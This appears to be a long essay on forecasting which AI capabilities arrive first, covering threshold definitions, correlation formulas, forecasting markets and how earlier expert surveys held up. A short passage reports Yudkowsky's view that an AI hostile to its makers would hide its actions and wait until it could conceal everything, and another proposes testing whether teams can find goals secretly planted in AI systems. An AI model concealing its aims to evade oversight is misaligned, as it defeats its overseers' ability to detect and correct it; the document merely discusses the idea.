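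Slow technical progress can also look fast in the output figures. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a case where AI grows steadily as a share of the economy but has no large effect on total output until just before it becomes transformative. A reply to that post calculates when this would happen if AI can replace people completely. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces as much as people do. AI has grown to that level from almost nothing over the previous four years, so total output has already doubled over those four years. But if AI's output grows fivefold every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only a third as much as people. Total output has then risen by only about a third in four years, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test.

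Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more awkward case in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. That is as fast as a takeoff can be, but output would never double in a year unless we count whatever the AI builds afterwards.

### Whether AI has thresholds at all

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI will cross a threshold that suddenly changes the world. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion made the Manhattan Project's success unmistakable and whose effects on the war and world politics came quickly. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of arrival nor such rapid effects. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

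Narayanan and Kapoor also find a serious flaw in each common way of defining AGI. OpenAI's 2018 definition refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets that definition depends on the world as much as on the system. An AI with all the skills of a medical researcher could not do the job if people refused to let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions concern how a system works inside, such as whether it truly understands causes, which is very hard to observe. Most definitions use test scores, but companies can build systems that do well on a test without being useful elsewhere. They add that AI may become able to do most of the work at very different times in different sectors.

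Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) gives reasons to expect AI's abilities to stay uneven. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics or code because the answers are easy to check, but it's harder to check whether a business strategy is good. A model can read a codebase, while much of a university grants manager's knowledge is about which colleague to ask. In some work, the AI also has to withstand people trying to make it fail, and some work is physical. So a threshold such as "human-level AI" combines abilities that may arrive years apart.

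Toner nevertheless wants people to pay more attention to order. If AI improves evenly, people can wait for better models before using AI for defence. If it improves unevenly, she thinks they should push now on alignment research, biodefence and cyberdefence, in the hope that AI becomes good at these early. She also wants to know how intensively people can use each ability, since some are easy to scale up 100,000 times and others are hard to use even once. A threshold may therefore need to state a quantity, such as the number of calls a detector can check in a day.

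These objections are strong against using AGI as one of the two thresholds, but much weaker against narrow thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, because they accept that they could be wrong about its limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced an organisation that will measure progress towards it. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Other researchers may prefer a different test, but this one covers a specific kind of work, and outsiders judge whether AI did it well enough.

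Some thresholds are sharp because the effects change suddenly, even if the technology improves smoothly. Yudkowsky points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of material could almost sustain one but produced very little power. He applies this to an AI that wants to act against its makers, which he says would wait if it could hide only 95% of what it was doing but might act if it could hide everything. That application is disputed, but the reactor clearly had a threshold that nobody had to choose.

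Most thresholds are less sharp than that. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a sudden advance by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology in general, where such jumps are very rare, though it regards the question as open. When progress is gradual, the date a threshold is crossed depends on where the forecaster sets it.

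When experts disagree about where a threshold lies, a range works better than a point. Suppose they disagree about whether a detector must catch 80% or 95% of imitations, and detectors reach 80% in March 2029 and 95% in October. If voice imitation passes its lowest plausible threshold in January 2030 and its highest in June, detection came first whichever thresholds are used. If it passes them in July and December 2029 instead, the ranges overlap, and it is fairer to say that the two capabilities arrived at about the same time. Forecasters should also agree in advance on how close two separate dates must be to count as a tie, since a company that takes six months to change its plans loses little by ignoring a two-week lead.

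### When one side's protection is another's weapon

People can agree on both thresholds and still argue about which capability is the protective one. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call the same technology "obviously" defensive and "obviously" offensive. Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles looks defensive, but many analysts argued that it would make the United States less afraid of retaliation, and so more likely to strike first. They also argued that it might provoke the Soviet Union into rash action. A second-strike force, which lets a country hit back after a nuclear attack, can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter attacks.

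Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective on balance, but a government could deny one to a group it wanted to harm, or immunise its own side before spreading a disease. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might limit global warming, but the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply of very many people. In 2019 Bostrom warned against developing forms of it that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own.

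Judging each pair against one named risk resolves much of the disagreement. A missile shield protects against a single missile launched by accident, whatever it does to relations between superpowers. A vaccine protects against a natural outbreak, but in an attacker's hands it raises the risk of a deliberate one. Geoengineering may lower the risk from warming while raising the risk that one person or country damages everyone's climate.

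Even if the only risk in question is nuclear war between two particular countries, Nielsen thinks the effect of second-strike forces still depends on the countries' institutions, military doctrine and relationship, and on how easily they could use the same weapons to strike first. A definition can't settle what that effect is, or how a planner should weigh a capability that lowers one risk and raises another. The planner should therefore look for the largest risk that the definition doesn't name.

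A forecast of order doesn't depend on the labels. Two people can estimate whether a missile shield will be working before a rival has a missile that evades it, even if they disagree about which would make war less likely. They need to settle the labels when they decide which technology to support. Nielsen recommends that independent people from varied backgrounds review such judgements regularly.

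### A checklist and two rewritten questions

Before asking anyone for a probability:

- Name the risk, and say how each capability raises or lowers it.
- Describe each task so that an outsider could test it.
- Set a level of reliability for each side separately, with a limit on false alarms if there can be any.
- Set a cost that the intended user could afford.
- Say who must have the capability, and at which of the four stages it begins to matter for each side.
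- Choose who will judge the result and from what evidence.
- Decide how close the dates must be to count as a tie, and what happens if AI reaches only one threshold or neither.

The question "Will defences against AI phone fraud arrive in time?" fails almost every item. A better version is "Will software that recognises imitated voices run by default on half of all mobile phones in France before imitated voices account for a tenth of the phone frauds in French police statistics? The software must catch 95% of imitations in an independent test and wrongly flag at most one genuine call in 100,000. Dates within three months of each other count as a tie. If only one event has happened by 2040, that event counts as first. If neither has, the question is void." The 2040 deadline is there only so that the question can close.

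"Will researchers solve alignment before AGI?" needs more work, because neither "solving alignment" nor "AGI" has an agreed test. One version is: "Will two independent teams each find the hidden goal in at least 19 of 20 AI systems that a third team has secretly trained to pursue one, before AI research makes as much progress in a single year as it did between 2022 and 2025? The systems must be as capable as the best ones that AI companies use internally at the time, and a panel named in advance will judge both events." The same rules for ties and for closing the question would apply. This version covers less than the original, because a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so teams could pass the test before they had reliable alignment methods. A planner worried about accidental goals would need a second question about them.

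## Estimating the probability that one threshold comes first

Once both thresholds have an agreed test, forecasters can estimate their order by forecasting each date and comparing the two, but this can discard most of what they know. Suppose a tool for imitating voices and a detector for spotting the imitations both need a new kind of chip, which is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034. After that, developers need one year to finish the imitation tool and three to finish the detector. The tool will arrive in 2029 or 2035, and the detector in 2031 or 2037. The tool is certain to come first, even though each date is uncertain by six years. A planner who saw only the two date forecasts and treated them as unrelated would give the detector a 25% chance of coming first, which is the chance of the detector arriving in 2031 and the tool in 2035 if the dates were independent.

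### A formula for two uncertain dates

Real dates depend on more than one chip. If the uncertainty about each date follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, and the two dates are jointly normal, the probability that A comes before B is

Φ( (μB − μA) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) ).

Here μA and μB are the mean dates of the two capabilities, and σA and σB are their standard deviations. Each date has about a two-thirds chance of falling within one standard deviation of its mean. The correlation ρ is 1 if the two dates always move in step, 0 if they are independent, and negative if a delay to one tends to go with an earlier date for the other. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

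The numerator is A's expected lead, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the gap between the two dates. The ρ term subtracts the uncertainty the dates share, because a delay that affects both equally doesn't change the gap.

Suppose the dangerous capability has a mean arrival date of 2030 and the protective one 2032, each with a standard deviation of four years. If the dates are independent, the standard deviation of the gap between them is √(16 + 16) = 5.66 years, and the dangerous capability comes first with probability Φ(2 / 5.66), or 0.64. If the forecast for each date stays the same but the correlation between the dates is 0.9, that standard deviation falls to √(32 − 28.8) = 1.79 years and the probability rises to Φ(2 / 1.79), or 0.87.

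Correlation helps much less to predict the order when the expected lead is short. With means half a year apart and a correlation of 0.9, the probability that the dangerous capability comes first is only 0.61.

| Correlation between the dates | Dangerous first, means two years apart | Dangerous first, means half a year apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
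| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes when the correlation is high, so a vague belief that the dates are "related" adds little. Correlation also helps less when the two forecasts have different spreads. If the standard deviations are two years and six years instead of four and four, a correlation of 0.9 gives a probability of only 0.68, because much of the uncertainty about the protective capability doesn't cancel.

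A higher correlation also makes a long gap less likely. If the mean dates are two years apart and the dates are independent, the dangerous capability has a 43% chance of leading by more than three years. With a correlation of 0.9, that chance falls to 29%, even though the dangerous capability is now much more likely to come first. A higher correlation may therefore reassure a planner who is worried about long exposure.

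The assumption about correlation can change a decision. The hospital group in the earlier example should harden its equipment unless the protective capability has more than a 60% chance of coming first. Suppose the group expects that capability a year before the dangerous one, and both dates have the same four-year standard deviation as before. If the dates are independent, the protective capability has a 57% chance of coming first, and the group should harden its equipment. If their correlation is 0.9, the chance is 71%, and the group should go ahead with its new online services.

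### Why the dates of AI capabilities move together

Two AI capabilities often depend on the same computing power, learning algorithms and investors. A shortage of chips, a better training method or a collapse in funding would move both arrival dates in the same direction. If this shared uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3.8 years, and each date has a separate, independent uncertainty of 1.3 years, then each date has a total standard deviation of about four years, and the correlation between the two dates is about 0.9.

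The uncertainty shared by the dates of different capabilities can be very large. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises a rival forecasting model because one of its 33 parameters could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter concerns whether the length of task AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Someone with no idea of its value cannot date automated coding, but it would probably also move the date of any other capability that depends on long coding tasks.

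Test scores provide some evidence of a shared factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different tests and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that the single weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* had put that share at about half, using different tests and models.

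Putting 0.73 into the formula would be a mistake, because these correlations are between the scores of different models, while ρ describes a forecaster's uncertainty about two dates. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. A general trend can also hide reversals between particular skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts most scores well, but that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

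Why the scores move together also matters. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives performance across tasks, from a "contingent" one, where developers invest in each skill separately but happen to improve them all at the same time. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest pattern in its data, in which Anthropic's Claude models stand out as strong at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and that did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. In a deep world, dates would stay correlated whatever developers did, whereas in a contingent one they would stay correlated only while developers kept investing in both skills. A funder would therefore have more chance of changing the order in a contingent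 world.

Some forecasters build the correlation into a joint model of several capabilities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates many possible futures in which AI's skill at coding and its skill at choosing experiments tend to improve quickly or slowly together. In 17% of all the simulations, progress becomes explosive enough that each doubling of AI's boost to AI research takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last. The share rises to 35% among simulations where AI surpasses the best human programmers by 2027. In the model, early automation of coding therefore tends to go with a shorter gap before superintelligence.

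Kokotajlo himself is unsure whether a later date for automation means a longer gap or a shorter one. If automation comes late, companies will have built up far more computing power by then, so the last stretch could be extremely fast.

### Skewed forecasts and thresholds that AI never reaches

A bell curve describes many AI forecasts poorly. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures Project forecasters, gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, while the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. A bell curve also puts probability on dates that have passed. One with a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of four years gives a 22% chance that AI had reached the threshold by December 2026. A forecaster who knows that it hadn't has to remove that probability and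 recalculate.

Forecasters can account for some of the skew by applying the formula to the logarithm of the waiting time, which gives the wait itself a long tail only on the late side. This works because taking logarithms never changes which of two waits is shorter. Suppose the median waits are four years for the dangerous capability and six for the protective one, and each has a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. The dangerous capability then has a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 11 years, and the protective one has the same chance of taking more than 16. The dangerous capability comes first with probability 0.64 if the waits are independent and 0.87 if their correlation is 0.9. These probabilities are the same as in the symmetrical example, so skew alone does not make the order unpredictable.

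Formulas based on dates don't cover a threshold that AI never reaches, so those cases need a separate term. Kokotajlo, for instance, gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of ever reaching the dangerous threshold and an independent 70% chance of ever reaching the protective one, and the dangerous one would come first 61% of the time if AI reached both. AI then reaches both, with the dangerous one first, in 41% of cases (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.61) and reaches only the dangerous one in another 28% (0.95 × 0.30), so the dangerous threshold comes first 69% of the time. With a pair such as automated AI research and reliable alignment methods, where some people doubt that the methods are possible at all, this correction could easily be larger than any adjustment for correlation.

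### A race at constant rates

A different model suits capabilities that are waiting for a breakthrough instead of following a trend. Suppose the dangerous capability has a constant chance per unit of time, λA, of arriving if it has not arrived yet, the protective one has a constant chance λB, and the two are independent. Then A comes first with probability

λA / (λA + λB).

*Review of the exponential distribution* (Sigman, 2016) proves this by adding up the probability that A arrives first over every possible arrival time x. A must arrive at time x, which has probability density λA·e^(−λA·x), and B must not have arrived yet, which has probability e^(−λB·x). Integrating the product over every x from zero upwards gives the formula.

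If the dangerous capability arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year and the protective one at 0.1, the average waits are five years and ten years. The dangerous capability comes first with probability 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. Doubling both rates cuts the average waits to 2.5 and 5 years, but the probability is still 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. A boom in AI research that raised both rates by the same proportion would bring both capabilities forward and leave their order as uncertain as before.

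Doubling both rates would still shorten the exposure. When the dangerous capability comes first, the protective one arrives an average of ten years later at the original rates and five years later at the doubled rates. Doubling only the protective rate would do more good, since it would also make the two capabilities equally likely to come first.

In this model, the time of the first arrival carries no information about which capability arrived. Sigman illustrates this with two computer monitors, one lasting four years on average and the other two years. The first failure comes after 16 months on average, whichever monitor fails. Likewise, if neither capability has arrived after ten years, a forecaster who trusts the constant rates should still give the dangerous one a two-thirds chance of arriving first.

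Constant rates are unrealistic for AI, where each advance builds on earlier ones. But the formula still gives the right probability that A comes first if both rates rise and fall by the same factor at every moment and at least one capability is certain to arrive eventually. If nobody knows whether the field as a whole will move fast or slowly, the two dates are correlated, but the odds that A comes first stay at two to one, because which breakthrough happens first is still a matter of chance. Correlated dates make the order predictable only when little uncertainty is specific to either capability, as with two skills on steady, measurable trends.

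### Evidence about a particular pair

The best evidence that one capability will come before another is that the second requires the first. In the AI Futures Project model, an "automated coder" can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, and a "superhuman AI researcher" makes all of the company's human researchers obsolete, including those who write code. The coder therefore can't arrive after the researcher. A prerequisite also limits date forecasts, because if B needs A, the chance that B arrives by any given year can't exceed the chance that A does.

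In most pairs, neither technology is a strict prerequisite for the other, and the factors Forethought would look at then affect different parts of the calculation. Technical requirements, investment, and political or social resistance mostly determine the expected dates, and a shared investor also raises the correlation between those dates. The time people need to adopt each technology adds a further delay. Forethought also asks whether funders and developers might deliberately push one technology ahead because of its expected effects.

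The delay for adoption can matter more than everything else in the estimate, including the laboratory forecast. In the pair with means half a year apart and a correlation of 0.9, the dangerous capability had a 61% chance of coming first in the laboratory. If turning it into a working tool takes six months, while doing the same for the protective capability takes thirty months, give or take a year, the dangerous tool's expected lead grows from half a year to two and a half years. The chance that it comes first rises to 89%.

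Forethought compares technologies by asking whether the existence of one suggests that the other already exists, which is almost the same as asking which comes first. For example, a forecaster can imagine the day a detector of imitated voices first passes its test, and ask how likely it is that a convincing imitation tool already exists. If the forecaster can't picture such a detector without convincing imitations to train it on, the imitation tool probably comes first.

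The Institute for Progress (IFP) names three predictors of where AI will succeed early: how easily a field's knowledge can be turned into data that a model can process (mostly text, for a language model), how quickly someone can check a proposed solution, and how quickly people can put a new capability to use. Programming and parts of mathematics, chemistry and biology do well on these criteria. Particle physics does badly because its data come from slow, expensive accelerator experiments.

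These predictors are better at ranking separate fields than at ranking attack against defence within one field. Finding and repairing a software flaw involve the same code, so a model can learn both from much the same data. The two tasks differ a little more in how easy they are to check, because a crash quickly proves a flaw, whereas a repair must also leave everything else working. They differ most in deployment, because an attacker can use a flaw the day it turns up, while a repair has to reach every user. A forecaster who applied these predictors would have expected finding flaws to come before repairing them, as it did in 2026. That only weakly supports the method, since it is easy to make such a list fit a known result.

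Even where the predictors agree, planners have to convert them into years or probabilities before they are much use. IFP gives no weights for the predictors, and a field with excellent data but slow deployment might come before or after one with poor data but fast deployment. The simplest approach is for several people to guess the expected lead in years separately, each with a range, and then check whether the resulting probabilities all fall on the same side of the probability at which the planner's decision would change.

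### Asking forecasters for an order

The organiser can ask forecasters directly, "How likely is it that AI reaches threshold A before threshold B?" The question should state how ties and thresholds that are never reached will be counted. The same forecasters should also forecast a date for each threshold, preferably on another day, so that they don't just make the two answers match. To compare the date forecasts with the direct answer, the organiser also needs the correlation between the two arrival dates.

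One method is to ask for it indirectly. Oakley (2024), in *Eliciting Dependent Distributions using Multivariate Normal Copulas*, describes the method with a medical trial at two centres, where an expert is unsure what proportion of patients will drop out at each. Adapted to dates, the question is "How likely is it that both capabilities arrive later than your median dates, or both arrive earlier?" Call the answer p. The correlation is then

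ρ = sin( π(p − ½) ),

with the angle in radians. An answer of 0.5 means that the dates are independent, 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.81, and a correlation of 0.9 requires an answer of about 0.86. Small differences matter here. With means two years apart and standard deviations of four years, moving p from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the chance that the dangerous capability comes first from 79% to 94%.

The method also works with skewed forecasts. A computer draws two correlated numbers from a normal distribution, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the date at that percentile in the forecast for each capability. After thousands of draws, the share in which the dangerous date is earlier is the implied probability of that order. (If a percentile falls in the part of the forecast that means "never", the program counts that capability as not arriving.)

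Forecasters can also state a correlation directly. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) used two experiments to compare six ways of asking people for correlations. Direct estimates were more accurate than the other methods, people found them easier, and they never led to mathematically inconsistent answers. Averaging the results of several methods could improve accuracy further. Experience with the quantities helped somewhat, so forecasters may do worse with AI thresholds because nobody has seen many pairs of them arrive.

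A plan that involves three capabilities needs one more check, because some sets of answers can't all be true. In Oakley's example, an expert says that the first and second quantities have a 0.8 chance of falling on the same side of their medians, and the first and third a 0.7 chance. The answer for the second and third must then be between 0.5 and 0.9. An expert who says 0.1 for that pair has to change at least one of the three answers.

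Suppose a forecaster says directly that the dangerous capability is 90% likely to come first, and gives the usual dates, 2030 and 2032, each with a standard deviation of four years. These answers are consistent only if the correlation between the dates is about 0.92, which means about an 87% chance that both capabilities arrive early or both arrive late. If the forecaster puts that chance at 70% instead, the dates imply only a 71% chance that the dangerous capability comes first. Either the direct answer of 90% is too confident or one of the other answers is wrong. The forecaster may know of something that the date forecasts left out, such as a near-prerequisite, so the organiser should ask for the reason before averaging the answers.

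When there are several forecasters, the organiser should work out each person's probability for the order first, then average those probabilities. Suppose one forecaster expects the two capabilities in 2029 and 2031, another expects them in 2039 and 2041, and both are sure of the order. Pooling their dates for each capability and treating the two pooled forecasts as independent would still give a 25% chance of the opposite order.

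### What forecasting platforms say about order

Few public forecasting questions are directly about which of two AI developments comes first. One on Metaculus is "Will mind uploading happen before AGI?", where mind uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. On 26 October 2026, 92 forecasters put the chance at 0.5%, so they thought the supposedly safer route to superintelligence that Bostrom discussed was very unlikely. In a related question, 85 forecasters gave a 4.5% chance that mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI. The two answers are compatible because the second probability includes any uploading that happens before AGI, so it should be at least as high as the first.

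In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that anyone would solve the control problem (roughly, how to keep a very capable AI under human control) before the creation of "weak" AGI. The low figure may partly reflect doubt that anyone could ever show that such a problem was solved.

A question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a more careful reference point. *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* defines AGI as a publicly released system that scores above 95% on a published scale of ten mental abilities. GPT-5 scored 58%. In December 2025 the market gave a 61% chance that Anthropic would activate ASL-4, the fourth of its levels of safety precautions, before AGI's release. The chance was 46% for ASL-5 and 48% for US unemployment passing 10%. These prices meant very little, because only seven people had traded. The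 wording would be easy to copy for other pairs of events, though it doesn't clearly cover the case in which nobody ever releases such a system.

On the same day, 357 Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI. The middle half of the forecast ran from eight months to almost ten years, a range strongly skewed towards long gaps.

The site's median date forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and adding the 28-month median gap puts superintelligence in January 2030. But the median for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, so superintelligence would seem to arrive ten months before general AI. That would make no sense if a superintelligent system can do everything a general one can. The forecasters did not necessarily make a mistake, because far more people answered the date questions than the gap question, a system might meet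 the definition of superintelligence without meeting the one for general AI, and the median gap need not equal the difference between two median dates. A planner should still find out which explanation is right before relying on any of the three numbers.

### Common errors

When someone has treated arrival dates as independent, the usual sign is an absurd result for a pair whose order should be obvious. Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 26 March 2028, and weakly general AI more than a 25% chance of arriving after that date. If the two dates were independent, general AI would have at least a 6% chance of arriving before weakly general AI. A spreadsheet or simulation that draws each date separately contains the same error, however detailed the two forecasts are.

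Another mistake is to compare only the medians. An order stated without a probability is a sign of this mistake. The order of the medians can even be the less likely one. Suppose the dangerous capability has a 55% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 45% chance of arriving in 2050, while the protective one has a 40% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2032. The medians are 2030 and 2032, so the dangerous capability looks earlier. But it comes first only if it arrives in 2030 and the protective one arrives in 2032. If the dates are independent, the probability of that is 0.55 × 0.60, or 33%.

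A forecast can also change the order of arrival. Suppose a funder reads that the dangerous capability has an 87% chance of coming first and pays for work that brings the protective one forward by eighteen months. The mean arrival dates are then half a year apart, and the chance falls to 61%. A forecaster who thinks the funder has a 50% chance of responding this way should say 74%. A forecast can instead hasten the development it predicts, as when a company reads that a rival is about to automate its research and rushes to do so first.

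A forecast that doesn't state how people will respond is a sign of this error. In 2026 the AI Futures Project forecasters noticed this ambiguity in their own work. Their documentation implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some of them had assumed no such slowdowns. Their forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, one forecaster gives automated coding a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

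A forecast of when a dangerous capability will arrive if nobody slows AI down is useful, but it can't be compared directly with an ordinary forecast for a protective capability, which includes every delay its author expects. The comparison would make the dangerous capability look more likely to come first than it is. It is safer to ask a forecaster for the order twice, once assuming that nobody changes course and once assuming that the planned programme goes ahead. The difference between the two answers is also the forecaster's estimate of how much the programme would change the order.

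## How well past forecasts of order have held up

Forecasts of order need to be scored separately from forecasts of dates. Someone who predicted in 2016 that AI would win a student mathematics contest in 2050 and do original mathematics in 2060, for example, missed both dates by decades but got the order right. The best data for scoring order comes from three surveys led by Katja Grace, which asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when AI would be able to do dozens of specific tasks.

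### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. At least 24 of them gave dates for each of 32 milestones. One milestone was folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. Another was matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students. A third, in research mathematics, was routinely choosing and proving theorems that top journals would publish, without human help.

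The median forecast for laundry was 5.6 years, earlier than for almost anything else on the list. The median was 33.8 years for the Putnam competition and 43.4 for research mathematics, which came last. The table compares the forecasts for these three milestones and three others with what happened.

| Milestone | Median forecast | First reached |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
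| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | not yet |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 |
| Do publishable research mathematics | 2059 | 2026 |

The dates in the last column involve some judgement. The poker program Pluribus beat elite professionals in 2019, OpenAI's Codex was writing short programs in 2021, and GPT-4 could write a good school essay in 2023. In late 2025 the model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, where the best student had scored 90. Research mathematics is dated to October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of new results. Robots had folded clothes in demonstrations by 2024, but more slowly than shop staff, and the table is based on the assumption that none has caught up since.

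The survey's forecasts covered six milestones and put 11 of the 15 possible pairs in the right order. Random guessing would get seven or eight right on average. All four mistakes involve laundry, which the researchers expected before Python code, school essays, the Putnam competition and research mathematics. The ten pairs that don't include laundry were all in the right order, even though the forecast dates for the two mathematical milestones were 25 and 33 years too late.

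The score doesn't depend much on the doubtful entries. If a robot matched shop staff earlier in 2026, before OpenAI's release, the count rises to 12 out of 15. If research mathematics counts as unmet because people chose the problems, one pair has no result yet and the count is 11 out of 14. A bigger weakness is that some pairs were easy to order. For example, few people in 2016 would have expected AI to do research mathematics before it played poker well.

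The survey also asked when a task would become feasible, which nobody can observe directly. The 2023 version defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Scoring the forecasts by when tasks were demonstrated therefore partly measures what companies wanted to build. For example, laundry may have been feasible for some time without anyone showing it, because AI companies have put far more money into language models than into folding shirts.

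The researchers predicted the lengths of the gaps much less accurately than the order. They expected almost ten years between the Putnam competition and research mathematics, but AI took less than one. They expected about 40 years between poker and research mathematics, but it took seven. A university that relied on the forecast order in 2016 would have been right to treat success in contests as an early warning, but wrong to expect a decade to prepare.

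### Mathematics before house wiring

The 2023 survey is a harder test, because its respondents had already seen ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks. The median forecast was more than ten years away for only six of them. Two of the six, working out the equations that govern a virtual world and replicating a good machine learning paper, are hard to score. The other four were physically installing the electrical wiring in a new home (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19), proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish (22), and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (27).

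AI reached the last two first. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 published results on 372 of them. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, while 42% came with complete computer-checkable proofs. The paper's very rough estimate is that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

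These were well-known questions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples, which a computer can search for by brute force, made up only about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

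There is no public sign of a robot that can wire a new house. AI also can't yet write a high-quality machine learning paper unaided, judging by the agent-written papers that expert reviewers rejected in a study by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. With both tasks counted as unmet, five of the six task pairs can be scored. The survey got four wrong and one right, since publishable theorems came slightly before the Riemann hypothesis.

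One out of five is a harsh score because respondents expected these tasks to take the longest and were guessing most about them. They probably did better on the other 33 tasks, all of which they expected within ten years. But a planner usually needs help ordering distant pairs of capabilities, where neither exists yet.

### Orders that cannot be true

Some of the answers in these surveys contradict each other. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked a smaller group the same question about every job. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job, and the date for jobs can't be later than the date for tasks. In 2016 respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2061 and every job by 2138. In 2022 the years were 2060 and 2164, and in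 2023 they were 2047 and 2116.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents who were asked when all jobs would be automated had first considered four particular occupations and named one likely to be among the last, which may have made them more cautious. Some may have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, although they were asked to ignore adoption. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Each of these is a reason to distrust an order inferred from two separate questions.

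A smaller contradiction appears in the 2016 answers from respondents who had studied in Asia. Their median forecast was 104 years for the automation of all jobs and 109 years for the job of AI researcher. AI researcher is one of those jobs, so they can't all be automated before it is.

The same figures also show that people can agree on an order while disagreeing widely about dates. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Yet Asian, European and North American respondents all expected truck drivers and shop assistants to be automated first, surgeons much later, and AI researchers last by a wide margin. (The Asian group expected truck drivers and shop assistants to be automated at almost the same time.) This shared order could still be wrong, and AI researchers may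 overestimate how hard their own work is. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics.

The format of a question can also change the apparent order. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task 17 years away. Those who were asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues average the two formats because nobody knows which is more accurate. A planner who takes the date of a dangerous capability from one format and the date of a protective capability from the other could get an order that reflects only the wording.

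### Jobs that looked hard

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, is the best-known ranking of occupations by how likely they are to be automatable. Working with other machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 jobs by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and on official descriptions of how much dexterity, originality, persuasion and similar skills each job needs. The model estimated the probability that each of 702 American occupations would be automatable within an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. The paper gave no dates, but many readers have used the probabilities as the order in which jobs will become automatable.

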